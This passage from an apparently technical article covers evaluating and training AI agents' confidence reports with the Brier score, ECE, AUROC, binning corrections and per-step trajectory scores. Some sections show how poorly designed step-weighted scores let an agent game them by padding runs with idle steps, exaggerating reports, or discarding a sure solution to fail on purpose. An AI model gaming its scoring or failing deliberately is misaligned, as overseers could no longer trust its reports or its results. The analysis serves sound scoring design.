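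Using the constant report as the baseline causes a different fault. Siegert argues that the baseline should be the forecast people would use if they didn't have the agent's, and that the overall average is often too weak. Suppose agent B's two groups are a benchmark's 50 easy tasks and its 50 hard ones. A user who knows each task's difficulty label and the usual success rates could report 0.9 for the easy tasks and 0.3 for the hard ones without asking the agent. Against that baseline, B's skill score is 0 instead of 0.375. A grader who mixes tasks of very different difficulty should compute resolution within each difficulty level as well as overall.

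### What ECE and AUROC miss

Papers on language models usually report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). With exact groups, ECE is Σ wₖ|cₖ − aₖ|, which is the calibration term with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure, counting ties as half. Agent B's 60 successes and 40 failures make 2,400 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400, or about 0.81.

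| Agent | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.175 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

ECE can't distinguish A from B because it ignores resolution. It also ranks D well ahead of C, though D's reports don't identify any failures. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this case, in which a model that is always highly confident can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

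AUROC can't distinguish B from C, because it depends only on the order of the reports. Agent B could report 0.51 and 0.50 instead of 0.9 and 0.3 without changing its AUROC. This change wouldn't matter to someone who inspects the lowest-ranked half of the work, but it would matter to someone who releases every patch with confidence above 0.8.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how much AUROC can miss. They ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, and recorded the model's reported confidence at every step of 201 tasks. The reports clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Adjusting them to fit the actual success rates changed AUROC by only 0.010, but improved a logarithmic score taken over the steps by 5.67 points. The original reports scored far worse than always reporting the success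 rate would have. The adjusted reports scored only 0.008 better than that baseline, so the model's confidence contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed. The improvement from adjustment would be smaller under the Brier rule, whose penalties are bounded. Raghu and colleagues also show that ECE does not measure resolution when a grader computes it on whole trajectories.

The Brier score responds to both kinds of fault, but the total can still hide which one an agent has. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, give a clear example. They had a small model with 2 billion parameters answer questions, almost all of them from SQuAD, where the answer is in an accompanying passage. About 81% of its answers were correct. They then compared several ways of assigning a confidence to each answer:

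| Source of the confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| The model judging its answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
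| Constant report of the success rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The classifier has the highest resolution in the table, but its large calibration term cancels the benefit, so its Brier score is no better than the constant report's. Alves and Vermeersch then accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5. When they used the classifier's confidence, 95% of the accepted answers were correct, and these made up 76% of all the correct answers. Almost every answer passed the threshold when they used the stated confidence, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 80% of all answers in that run.

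A developer can correct the classifier's numbers afterwards by mapping each one to the past success rate of answers that received it. This would lower the classifier's Brier score to roughly 0.09 if the mapping held on new questions. No such mapping can fix the stated confidence, because rescaling the numbers without changing their order can't separate answers that the model ranked equally.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower success rates. If agent B swapped its reports, giving 0.3 to the tasks that usually succeed and 0.9 to those that usually fail, its resolution would still be 0.09. However, its calibration term would rise from 0 to 0.36, and its AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.19. A grader should therefore always read resolution together with the calibration term.

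### How bins distort the terms

Agents A to D use at most two confidence values each, so their groups are easy to form. When an agent uses many values, a grader usually sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and uses each bin's average confidence as cₖ. The results then depend on where the bins begin and end.

A wide bin can hide miscalibration when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Suppose an agent reports 0.8 on 50 tasks, all of which succeed, and 1.0 on another 50, of which 40 succeed. Grouping tasks by exact confidence gives an ECE of 0.2 and a calibration term of 0.04. If one bin covers everything from 0.8 to 1.0, its average confidence and success rate are both 0.9, so both measures are zero.

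Results on real data also change with the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted success rate against confidence for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and the plots differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. For GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly reported a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly could put a large share of its reports in another bin. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method ranks first, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers rarely justify these choices.

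The simplest remedy, where there are enough tasks, is to group them by exact stated confidence instead of using bins. This can work for an agent that uses 15 to 28 distinct values, as the models in Dai and Wang's tests did. Otherwise, bins with equal numbers of tasks are usually better than bins of equal width, because no bin is nearly empty. Sahoo sets the number of equal-count bins by rounding up log₂ N + 1, where N is the number of tasks, with a minimum of five. This gives 8 bins for 100 tasks and 11 for 1,000. Equal counts don't work well when half the reports are exactly 1.0, since tasks with the same stated confidence belong in the same bin.

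*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECESweep, which keeps adding bins for as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. This replaces an arbitrary number of bins with a rule that other graders can repeat. Graders should choose a binning method before seeing the results and use the same one for every agent.

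Binning also makes the formula inexact, because Murphy's three terms add up to the Brier score only when all the reports in each bin are the same. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derived the missing amount in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. It is the variance of the reports within each bin minus twice their covariance with the outcomes, averaged over all tasks. The covariance is positive when higher reports within a bin go with more successes.

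If a careless grader puts all of Agent C's reports in one bin, the three terms add up to 0.0875 more than the Brier score. The average report is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.6, so the calibration term is 0.0225 and the uncertainty term is 0.24. Resolution is zero because there is only one bin. The terms therefore sum to 0.2625, while the Brier score is 0.175. The difference equals the variance of C's reports, 0.0625, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes, 0.15, which is −0.0875.

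Stephenson and colleagues found, in an example with 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, that the three terms together gave a score up to 25% above the true Brier score when there were few bins. They recommend adding the leftover to the resolution, with its sign reversed. This gives agent C a resolution of 0.0875 even with a single bin, close to the exact value of 0.09. Siegert's score differences put the leftover in the calibration term instead. With one bin, C's calibration term would be 0.175 − 0.24 = −0.065. A negative value means the bins are too coarse, because replacing the reports with bin averages made the forecasts worse.

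A grader should at least combine the three terms and compare the result with the Brier score calculated task by task. A clear mismatch means that confidence values vary within the bins in a way the three terms don't capture.

### Small samples

Using more bins reduces the leftover but makes another problem worse. Even an honest agent's success rates won't match its reports exactly on a limited number of tasks, and the calibration term counts these chance gaps as miscalibration. With N tasks in all, an honest agent's calibration term averages

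Σ cₖ(1 − cₖ)/N,

where the sum has one entry per group. For agent B this is (0.09 + 0.21)/100 = 0.003. But if an honest agent reports 20 different values between 0.4 and 0.6, five times each, its calibration term averages about 0.05, twice that of the overconfident agent C. At the extreme, when every task has its own confidence value, each group contains one task. The calibration term then equals the whole Brier score and the resolution equals the whole uncertainty term, even if the agent picked its numbers at random.

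*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured the same effect on ECE by drawing random subsets from 771 test sentences. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. Subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily, however, so ECE varies less across them than it would across independent samples of that size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this kind of bias fades only if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of tasks.

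Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives a correction that Ferro and Fricker proposed in 2012. The grader first computes

b = (1/N) Σ aₖ(1 − aₖ)nₖ/(nₖ − 1),

where nₖ is the number of tasks in group k, leaving out groups with only one task. The corrected calibration term is the original minus b. The resolution also loses b, but then gains a(1 − a)/(N − 1), and the uncertainty term gains that same amount, so the total doesn't change. For agent C, b is 0.0031, which lowers the calibration term from 0.025 to 0.022 and the resolution from 0.090 to 0.089. For agent B, the corrected calibration term is −0.0031. A true calibration term can't be negative, so a grader should report such a value as zero.

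Siegert tested the correction on simulated forecasts with six confidence values and 250 outcomes, repeated 100 times. The true calibration term was 0.034. The uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. But the estimate's standard deviation across repetitions was about 0.012, nearly four times the uncorrected bias. The correction is worth making because it is easy, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks.

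A grader also needs to know whether a calibration term is larger than luck would produce. Suppose an agent's results are as follows:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |

The calibration term is 0.012. To find what a perfectly calibrated agent would score, the grader can draw a random outcome for every task, using the stated confidence as its chance of success, and recompute the term a thousand times. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same kind of resampling to put bands on their calibration plots. Here the formula above gives the average without simulation. It is 0.0071, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so chance alone could easily produce 0.012. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks involving ten faults in the same program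 may succeed or fail together, which would make the gaps due to chance larger.

### Methods without fixed bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to determine the groups. Their method, CORP, assumes that the true success rate never falls as the stated confidence rises. An algorithm goes through the confidence values from lowest to highest. Whenever a group has a lower success rate than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined rate. It repeats this until no group has a lower rate than the one before it.

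In the table above, the success rate drops from 0.80 at a confidence of 0.7 to 0.60 at 0.8. The algorithm merges these two groups, which have 28 successes in 40 tasks, so the rates become 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The original reports have a Brier score of 0.176, and replacing them with these rates lowers it to 0.168, so the calibration term is 0.008. A constant report of 0.72 scores 0.2016, so the resolution is 0.0336. Grouping by exact value would have given a calibration term of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.0376. The difference of 0.004 in each comes from the drop between 0.7 and 0.8, which CORP treats as noise.

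The CORP terms always add up to the Brier score, and two graders with the same data get the same answer. CORP also handles reversed reports properly. If agent B swapped its 0.9 and 0.3, the algorithm would merge everything into one group with a success rate of 0.6, so resolution would be zero and the calibration term 0.27. CORP doesn't remove small-sample bias. It fits the corrected rates to the same outcomes it scores, so even an honest agent gets a calibration term above zero.

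Another approach fits a smooth function that turns stated confidence into an estimated success rate. According to *V-ECE* (2026), an estimate of the average absolute gap between confidence and success rate can be right even if this function is imprecise, as long as it correctly identifies whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. To estimate the squared gap in Murphy's calibration term, the function also has to get the size of the gap right. The grader should fit the function on separate tasks, which takes data that small benchmarks may not have. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a smoothed ECE alongside versions with equal-width and equal-count bins, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the method.

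A grader with very few tasks can split the score without using groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) discusses a formula in which the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus the variance of the reports, plus the squared difference between average confidence and success rate, minus twice the covariance of reports and outcomes. For agent C this is 0.24 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 − 0.15 = 0.175. Before squaring, the difference shows whether an agent is overconfident on average, and even a small sample can estimate it fairly well. But it misses errors that cancel out, such as those of the agent that reported 0.8 on tasks that always succeeded and 1.0 on tasks that succeeded 80% of the time.

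### Penalizing the total or reporting the terms

Graders should use the whole Brier score to reward an agent or decide a ranking. If they penalized only the calibration term, agent B could report 0.6 on every task without penalty, so it would have no reason to flag its weak work. The calibration term also has to be computed over a group of tasks, whereas training requires a reward for each attempt. Rewarding only resolution would not work either, because B could report 0.51 and 0.50 and keep all of its resolution.

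Separate terms are more useful for deciding what to fix. Agent C needs only a table that converts 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.3, though the grader should check the table on new tasks before relying on it. Agent A needs better evidence about its own work, perhaps from running more tests before it reports, because no conversion would help it. A company that plans to use its own records to recalibrate an agent should choose mainly by resolution, because it can remove much of the calibration term itself.

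The terms should also appear separately when agents have different success rates, as B and D do, because the total scores then mix forecasting with accuracy. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares several kinds of self-rating by the same models and reports only calibration and resolution. It can omit the uncertainty term because that term is identical for all ratings of the same model's answers to the same tasks. The term differs between agents, and a reader needs each agent's success rate to interpret the other two terms.

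With few tasks, the total Brier score is more trustworthy than its calibration and resolution terms because it needs no groups and avoids the bias described above. Each group adds at most 0.25/N, on average, to an honest agent's calibration term, where N is the total number of tasks. With five groups, this bias is at most 0.0025 for 500 tasks but can reach 0.025 for 50 tasks, which is as large as agent C's entire calibration term.

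## Scoring confidence at each step of a long task

An agent working on a 30-step task can report its confidence at every step, and someone monitoring it could use those reports to stop the run early or take over. Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence before, during and after tasks, and some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. To score reports made during a task, a grader needs to specify which outcome each report refers to and combine the reports so that the agent gets its best expected score by reporting honestly.

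### What each report predicts

The natural target for the agent's confidence at step t, cₜ, is the true chance pₜ that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Each run gets only one verdict, y, so every confidence report in the run is scored against it. In principle, a grader could estimate pₜ by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds.

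An honest report can rise and fall during a run. A coding agent might start at 0.4, move to 0.7 when it finds the faulty function, and drop to 0.5 when it learns that another program depends on that function. But the expected change at each step must be zero. If pₜ is 0.5 and the next test result will move it to either 0.8 or 0.3, the move to 0.8 must have a 40% chance, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Across many tasks, an honest agent's first and last reports should therefore have about the same average. If the first reports average 0.9 and the last ones 0.6, at least one of the two sets is miscalibrated, and a grader can see this before any verdicts come in.

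The chance that the whole task succeeds differs from the chance that the current step is right. Opening the correct file is almost certainly a good step, but the repair may still have only a 40% chance of passing its tests. An edit that breaks the program is a bad step, but the agent can undo it and may still succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, adds that long tasks often have many valid routes, so several actions can be right at the same step. This makes the final outcome a much clearer label than the correctness of each step.

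### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu and colleagues score every report against the final outcome and add up the results, using weights fixed in advance. They call this the Trajectory Proper Score. With the Brier rule, the penalty for a run is

Σ wₜ(cₜ − y)²,

where the weights wₜ are all positive and add up to 1.

Honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty because each report cₜ appears in only one term, and that term's expected value is lowest when cₜ equals pₜ. The terms share an outcome, but the expected value of their sum is still the sum of their expected values. Every weight is positive, so a dishonest report at any step raises the expected total.

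The default weights fall steadily from the first step to the last. For a four-step run, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that reports confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 has a penalty of 0.157 if it succeeds and 0.417 if it fails. Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight because a misjudgment there can affect everything that follows. Equal weights make more sense if every step matters equally to whoever is watching the run.

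### Why averaging the reports first fails

Applying the Brier rule to each report separately captures differences that averaging the reports first would hide. If one agent reports 0.2 and then 0.8, and another reports 0.5 twice, both average 0.5, so scoring the average gives each a penalty of 0.25 whether the task succeeds or fails. Scoring each step with equal weights gives the first agent a penalty of 0.34 and the second 0.25. The difference matters because a supervisor might stop a run at 0.2 but not at 0.5.

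Averaging an agent's confidence reports before scoring them can also reward exaggeration. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, a task has a 0.5 chance of success at step 1. At step 2 the agent gets a clue that moves the chance to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. If the chance rises to 0.7, the honest reports of 0.5 and 0.7 average 0.6, but an average of 0.7 would get the best expected score. The agent can reach that average by reporting 0.9 at step 2. If the chance falls to 0.3, it can bring the average down to 0.3 by reporting 0.1.

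| Scoring method | Expected penalty, honest | Expected penalty, exaggerated at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the reports, then score | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Score only the last report | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score each report, then average the penalties | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Scoring only the last report keeps that report honest but gives the agent no reason to take care over the earlier ones. Scoring the lowest report lets the agent reduce its expected penalty from 0.23 to 0.21 by reporting 1 at step 1, so that only the later reports determine the minimum.

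An average can still be useful for ranking runs. In Raghu and colleagues' Tau2-Bench runs, the average of the confidence reports separated successes from failures better than the last report did (AUROC 0.628 versus 0.536). The last report did better on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several searches. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also averaged stated confidence over the turns of Tau2-Bench conversations. The AUROC ranged from 0.523 for Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks to 0.685 for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, and in most of the tests the average was only a little better than chance.

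Trajectory ECE, another common measure, also reduces each run to one number. It then groups runs into bins by that number and compares each bin's average with its success rate, so it ignores resolution, as ordinary ECE does.

*Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* is a shorter version of the same work. In it, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn that a rule for handing tasks to a person will misfire if it relies on reports that look acceptable on these measures but are badly wrong as probabilities.

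### Results from complete runs

On Tau2-Bench, Raghu and colleagues found that recalibration barely changed AUROC but greatly improved the logarithmic Trajectory Proper Score. The size of that improvement depends partly on how they capped reported confidence. They treated a report of 1 as 0.999999, so each such report on a failed run received a penalty of 13.8. A lower cap would have made the improvement smaller.

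Their Brier results don't have this problem, and they cover StrategyQA and HotpotQA as well, using the same model.

| Benchmark | Completed runs | Success rate | Brier penalty as stated | After recalibration | Constant report of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 84.2% | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.133 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 58.3% | 0.356 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| Tau2-Bench | 201 | 44.3% | 0.543 | 0.243 | 0.247 |

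On all three benchmarks, the stated confidences scored worse than reporting the same confidence every time would have. Recalibration corrected their scale. On Tau2-Bench, for example, it changed confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 to about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. But the recalibrated confidences beat the constant one by at most 0.005, because the original ones contained so little information about which runs would succeed.

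### Runs that hit a step limit

Long tasks usually have a step limit, and a grader has to decide how to score a run that reaches it. In Raghu and colleagues' tests on WebShop, a simulated online store with a limit of 30 steps, 163 of 500 runs finished, 145 hit the limit, and 192 ended because the program running the agent couldn't read its output. The finished runs averaged about 10 steps, so excluding runs that hit the limit would remove most of the long and probably harder ones. The agent's average confidence differed by only 0.007 between the runs that finished and those that hit the limit.

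Counting the runs that hit the limit as failures lowered the average logarithmic penalty from 0.816 to 0.657. The penalty fell because the agent's recalibrated reports averaged 0.38 and low reports score well on runs that count as failures, not because the agent got better at forecasting. With another measure of confidence, based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote, confidence averaged about 0.70 and the penalty rose by 2.07.

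Raghu and colleagues treat the outcome of a run that is cut off as unknown, because the agent might have succeeded with more time. Their exact method estimates the chance that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued from the stopping point, then uses that chance to weight the penalties for success and failure. For example, if the agent reported 0.4 confidence and had an estimated 24% chance of succeeding, the Brier penalty is 0.24 × 0.36 + 0.76 × 0.16, or about 0.21. Counting the run as a failure would give 0.16.

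A test of the exact method on HotpotQA resumed runs that had hit the seven-step limit, up to ten times each. Of the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, 68% never succeeded and 23% succeeded more than half the time. The average chance of success was 0.24. The shortcut of counting all of them as failures gave an average logarithmic penalty of 0.469, compared with 0.574 under the exact method, so it made the forecasts look better than they were.

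A grader can avoid most of this difficulty by asking for "the probability that you will complete this task within 30 steps", so that a run that hits the limit has failed. Raghu and colleagues prove that counting these runs as failures is a proper way to score the chance of succeeding before the limit. The grader needs the exact method only to learn what would have happened with more time. In their tests, the prompt asked whether the task would eventually be solved.

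Raghu and colleagues excluded runs with unreadable output because malformed output is itself a sign that the agent is struggling. This is reasonable in a study of scoring methods, but a grader comparing agents shouldn't drop these runs, for the same reason it shouldn't drop missing reports. It can count these runs as failures and score their readable reports.

### When the agent controls the number of steps

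The proof of honest reporting requires weights fixed in advance, but Raghu and colleagues calculate them from the number of steps each run took. They say the theorem then applies for each fixed run length. But an agent usually doesn't know how long its run will be, and the length is often related to the outcome.

Suppose a task has an even chance of success at step 1, and successful runs take two steps while failed runs take ten. Under the default weights, the first report has a weight of 0.67 if the run succeeds and 0.18 if it fails. The agent therefore gets its best expected score by first reporting 0.67/(0.67 + 0.18), or about 0.79, although the honest value is 0.5.

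Attempts at a task can differ greatly in length. On household tasks in a text environment, Hathidara found that 20.1% of an untrained agent's attempts succeeded but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so failed attempts were on average about four times as long as successful ones.

An agent can also exploit these weights by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose it reports 0.5 for five steps and then confirms that it has succeeded. Stopping there gives a penalty of 0.25. If it instead takes 15 idle steps and reports 1 at each, the first five reports count for less and the penalty falls to about 0.11.

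One remedy is to calculate the weights from the step limit, which is the same for every run. The grader also asks for one last report after the run ends and before revealing the verdict, and gives it the weight of all the unused steps. In the two-step and ten-step example, the first report now has the same weight in both cases, so 0.5 is the best report again. Padding the run no longer helps, because it can't change the weight of the early reports.

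### When penalties add up over steps

Weights that add up to 1 also keep the penalty in proportion to the reward for success. Suppose a grader gives one point for completing a task and subtracts a Brier penalty with a weight of 0.2 at each of 20 steps. The weight looks small, but the total is 4. If p stays constant throughout, an honest run has an expected reward of

p − 20 × 0.2 × p(1 − p) = p − 4p(1 − p).

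An honest run has a negative expected reward whenever p is below 0.75, which follows from the general limit for λ. At p = 0.6, its expected reward is −0.36, while an agent that fails on purpose and reports 0 at every step gets 0. The threshold is lower if the agent learns more about the outcome as it works. If it knows the outcome after ten steps, the last ten reports have no penalty, and an honest run's expected reward is negative only when the initial p is below 0.5.

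Early reports can also give an agent a reason to fail even when success is certain. Suppose the agent honestly reports 0.1 for ten steps and then finds a solution that is sure to work. If it submits the solution, it earns one point but loses 10 × 0.2 × 0.81 = 1.62 for its ten earlier reports, for a total score of −0.62. If it discards the solution and reports 0 from then on, its total score is −0.02.

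Giving each of the 20 steps a weight of 0.05 solves both problems. Submitting the solution then earns 0.595, while discarding it loses 0.005. As with a single report, a total weight of 1 or less ensures that success scores at least as well as failure, whatever the agent reported earlier.

Raghu and colleagues advise against using their score alone to train an agent's behavior. Their proof assumes that the agent acts the same way whatever confidence it reports, but training could change which situations it gets into. They suggest using the score to train only the part of a system that produces the confidence.

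### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara trained an agent on its own confidence at each step, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The three text environments were household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At each step, the model chose an action and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the episode would succeed. A missing or unreadable number counted as a probability of 0.5.

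The first experiments used recorded attempts by the untrained model, one per game, so the model being trained never acted in the environment. For each recorded step, the model earned 0.5 points for choosing the recorded action, 0.2 for stating a readable confidence, and up to 0.3 for a confidence close to the recorded outcome under the Brier rule.

The next table gives the AUROC for stated confidence on new recordings. The baseline uses only the step number and the length of the model's output. The last column is for the trained confidence after Hathidara removed the part that those two variables could explain.

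| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length | Trained, with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The baseline beats the trained confidence in two environments, but the last column is well above 0.5 in all three. The same correction left the untrained model between 0.479 and 0.534, so training taught the model something beyond how far along it was in the task. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they are based on about 20 successful steps.

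The untrained model's scores also make the improvement look larger than it was. That model often gave no readable confidence, and those steps counted as 0.5. On the steps where it did give a number, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. A measure of how unpredictable its words were did better without any training, at 0.741 and 0.667.

Hathidara then compared six ways of rewarding confidence on WebShop:

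| Reward for confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.882 |
| Brier | 0.864 |
| Ranking successes above failures | 0.845 |
| Absolute error | 0.839 |
| Logarithmic | 0.828 |
| Payoff from deciding whether to continue | 0.820 |
| None, task reward only | 0.559 |
| Untrained model | 0.502 |

The differences among the six are small enough to be due to chance, and a second Brier run scored 0.823. Changing the training algorithm made a larger difference in a related test, raising AUROC from 0.61–0.68 to 0.80–0.88. Absolute error did about as well as the Brier rule here, even though it rewards moving every report to 0 or 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, this comparison doesn't justify using absolute error when the reports have to work as probabilities.

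### Training a live agent

In the second set of experiments, the model acted in ALFWorld and learned from its own attempts. Training compared its six attempts at each task with one another. Each step's update used the final outcome and the reward for that step's confidence. Penalties from 20 steps therefore weren't added together and weighed against one point for success, and the balance at each step was the same as with λ = 1.

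Besides the Brier term, the reward included a spread bonus of 0.10 × 4c(1 − c), meant to stop the model from reporting only 0 or 1. The bonus is largest at c = 0.5, so it changes the best report. Leaving out the parts that don't depend on c, the expected reward is

−(c − p)² + 0.4c(1 − c).

Its slope is −2(c − p) + 0.4(1 − 2c). Setting this to zero gives

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

An agent that is certain to fail should then report 0.14, and one that is certain to succeed should report 0.86. The honest report is still the best one only at p = 0.5.

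Two of the four versions replaced this bonus with one for moving away from the group's average confidence. At the same weight, and if the bonus stays below its cap, the best report exaggerates the distance between p and that average by two-thirds. Two versions also used a "balanced" Brier term, which gives successes and failures equal total weight within each group of six. If one attempt in six succeeds, that success counts five times as much as each failure, and the balanced term by itself pulls the group's reports toward 0.5 instead of 1/6. None of the four rewards is strictly proper.

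Hathidara tested each version on 128 new tasks. The format-only control received the task reward and a reward for reporting confidence in a readable format, but no reward for accurate confidence.

| Training reward | Attempts that succeeded | AUROC, first three steps | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.253 |
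| Brier, spread bonus | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.052 |
| Balanced Brier, spread bonus | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.054 |
| Brier, distance bonus | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Balanced Brier, distance bonus | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

Success rates hardly changed, so the agents did not learn to fail on purpose. Most of the large drop in the Brier score came from learning that success was rare, as Hathidara also points out. Only 4.6% to 5.7% of steps, depending on the agent, belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always reported that rate as its confidence would have had a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, and the trained agents' scores fall in the same range.

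The formula for the spread bonus predicts the average confidence fairly well. With a success rate of about 5% across all steps, it predicts an average confidence of about 0.18, and the two versions with that bonus averaged 0.16. The fit is worse for the first three steps, where the formula predicts about 0.28 and the actual average was below 0.19.

Those early steps also provide the best evidence that the agent learned to recognize likely failures. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. Counting steps can't explain this, because a rule that gives later steps lower confidence has a chance-level AUROC over the first three steps. Over the whole run, the same rule had an AUROC of at least 0.827, while none of the trained agents exceeded 0.80, because failed attempts last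 longer and most late steps therefore belong to failures. A grader should compare confidence reports made at the same step, since otherwise an agent that only counts steps could appear to have good judgment.

Hathidara also asked whether the agent had learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones or good attempts from bad ones. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. No version met the criterion for improvement that Hathidara had set in advance, though the comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks per version. The change was clearer at the first step, before any feedback, where AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent seems to have learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, which could help someone decide which tasks need a person's attention. There is little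 sign that it could tell when a particular attempt was going wrong.

In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at separating attempts at the same task during the first few steps, and its success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. But a control run did not show whether the better forecasts came from the Brier term or from more readable replies. On live WebShop tasks, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to judge its confidence. A 14-billion-parameter version improved slightly in ALFWorld, but the gain could be due to chance.

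Each live version had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the differences among the four ALFWorld rewards. Hathidara also ran no live version with the Brier term alone. Such a run would show whether removing the bonus brings the average report closer to the true success rate, as the formula predicts, or lets the reports collapse to 0 and 1.

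## Training a model on accuracy and the Brier penalty together

A developer can also train a model on the combined reward, usually through reinforcement learning. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

### One training step

Most experiments with this reward use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. One step works as follows:

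1. The model answers the same question several times and states a confidence each time. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The grader computes the combined reward, y − (c − y)², for each attempt.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
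5. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question:

| Verdict | Confidence | Combined reward | Advantage | Advantage under accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.60 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.06 | −0.5 |
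| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.5 |

Rewarding accuracy alone discourages the two wrong answers equally, while the combined reward discourages the confident one almost four times as strongly as the doubtful one.

A single training step can reinforce overconfidence, since a lucky guess with a confidence of 0.9 also gets a large advantage. These errors average out over many questions, so honest confidence still gets the highest reward in the long run.

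The penalty also lets the model learn from questions on which every attempt fails. Under accuracy alone, every attempt at such a question gets a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. With the penalty, four wrong answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have advantages of −0.49, −0.04, +0.23 and +0.31. The model learns to report lower confidence, though it still doesn't learn the answer.

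### What RLCR promises and how it works

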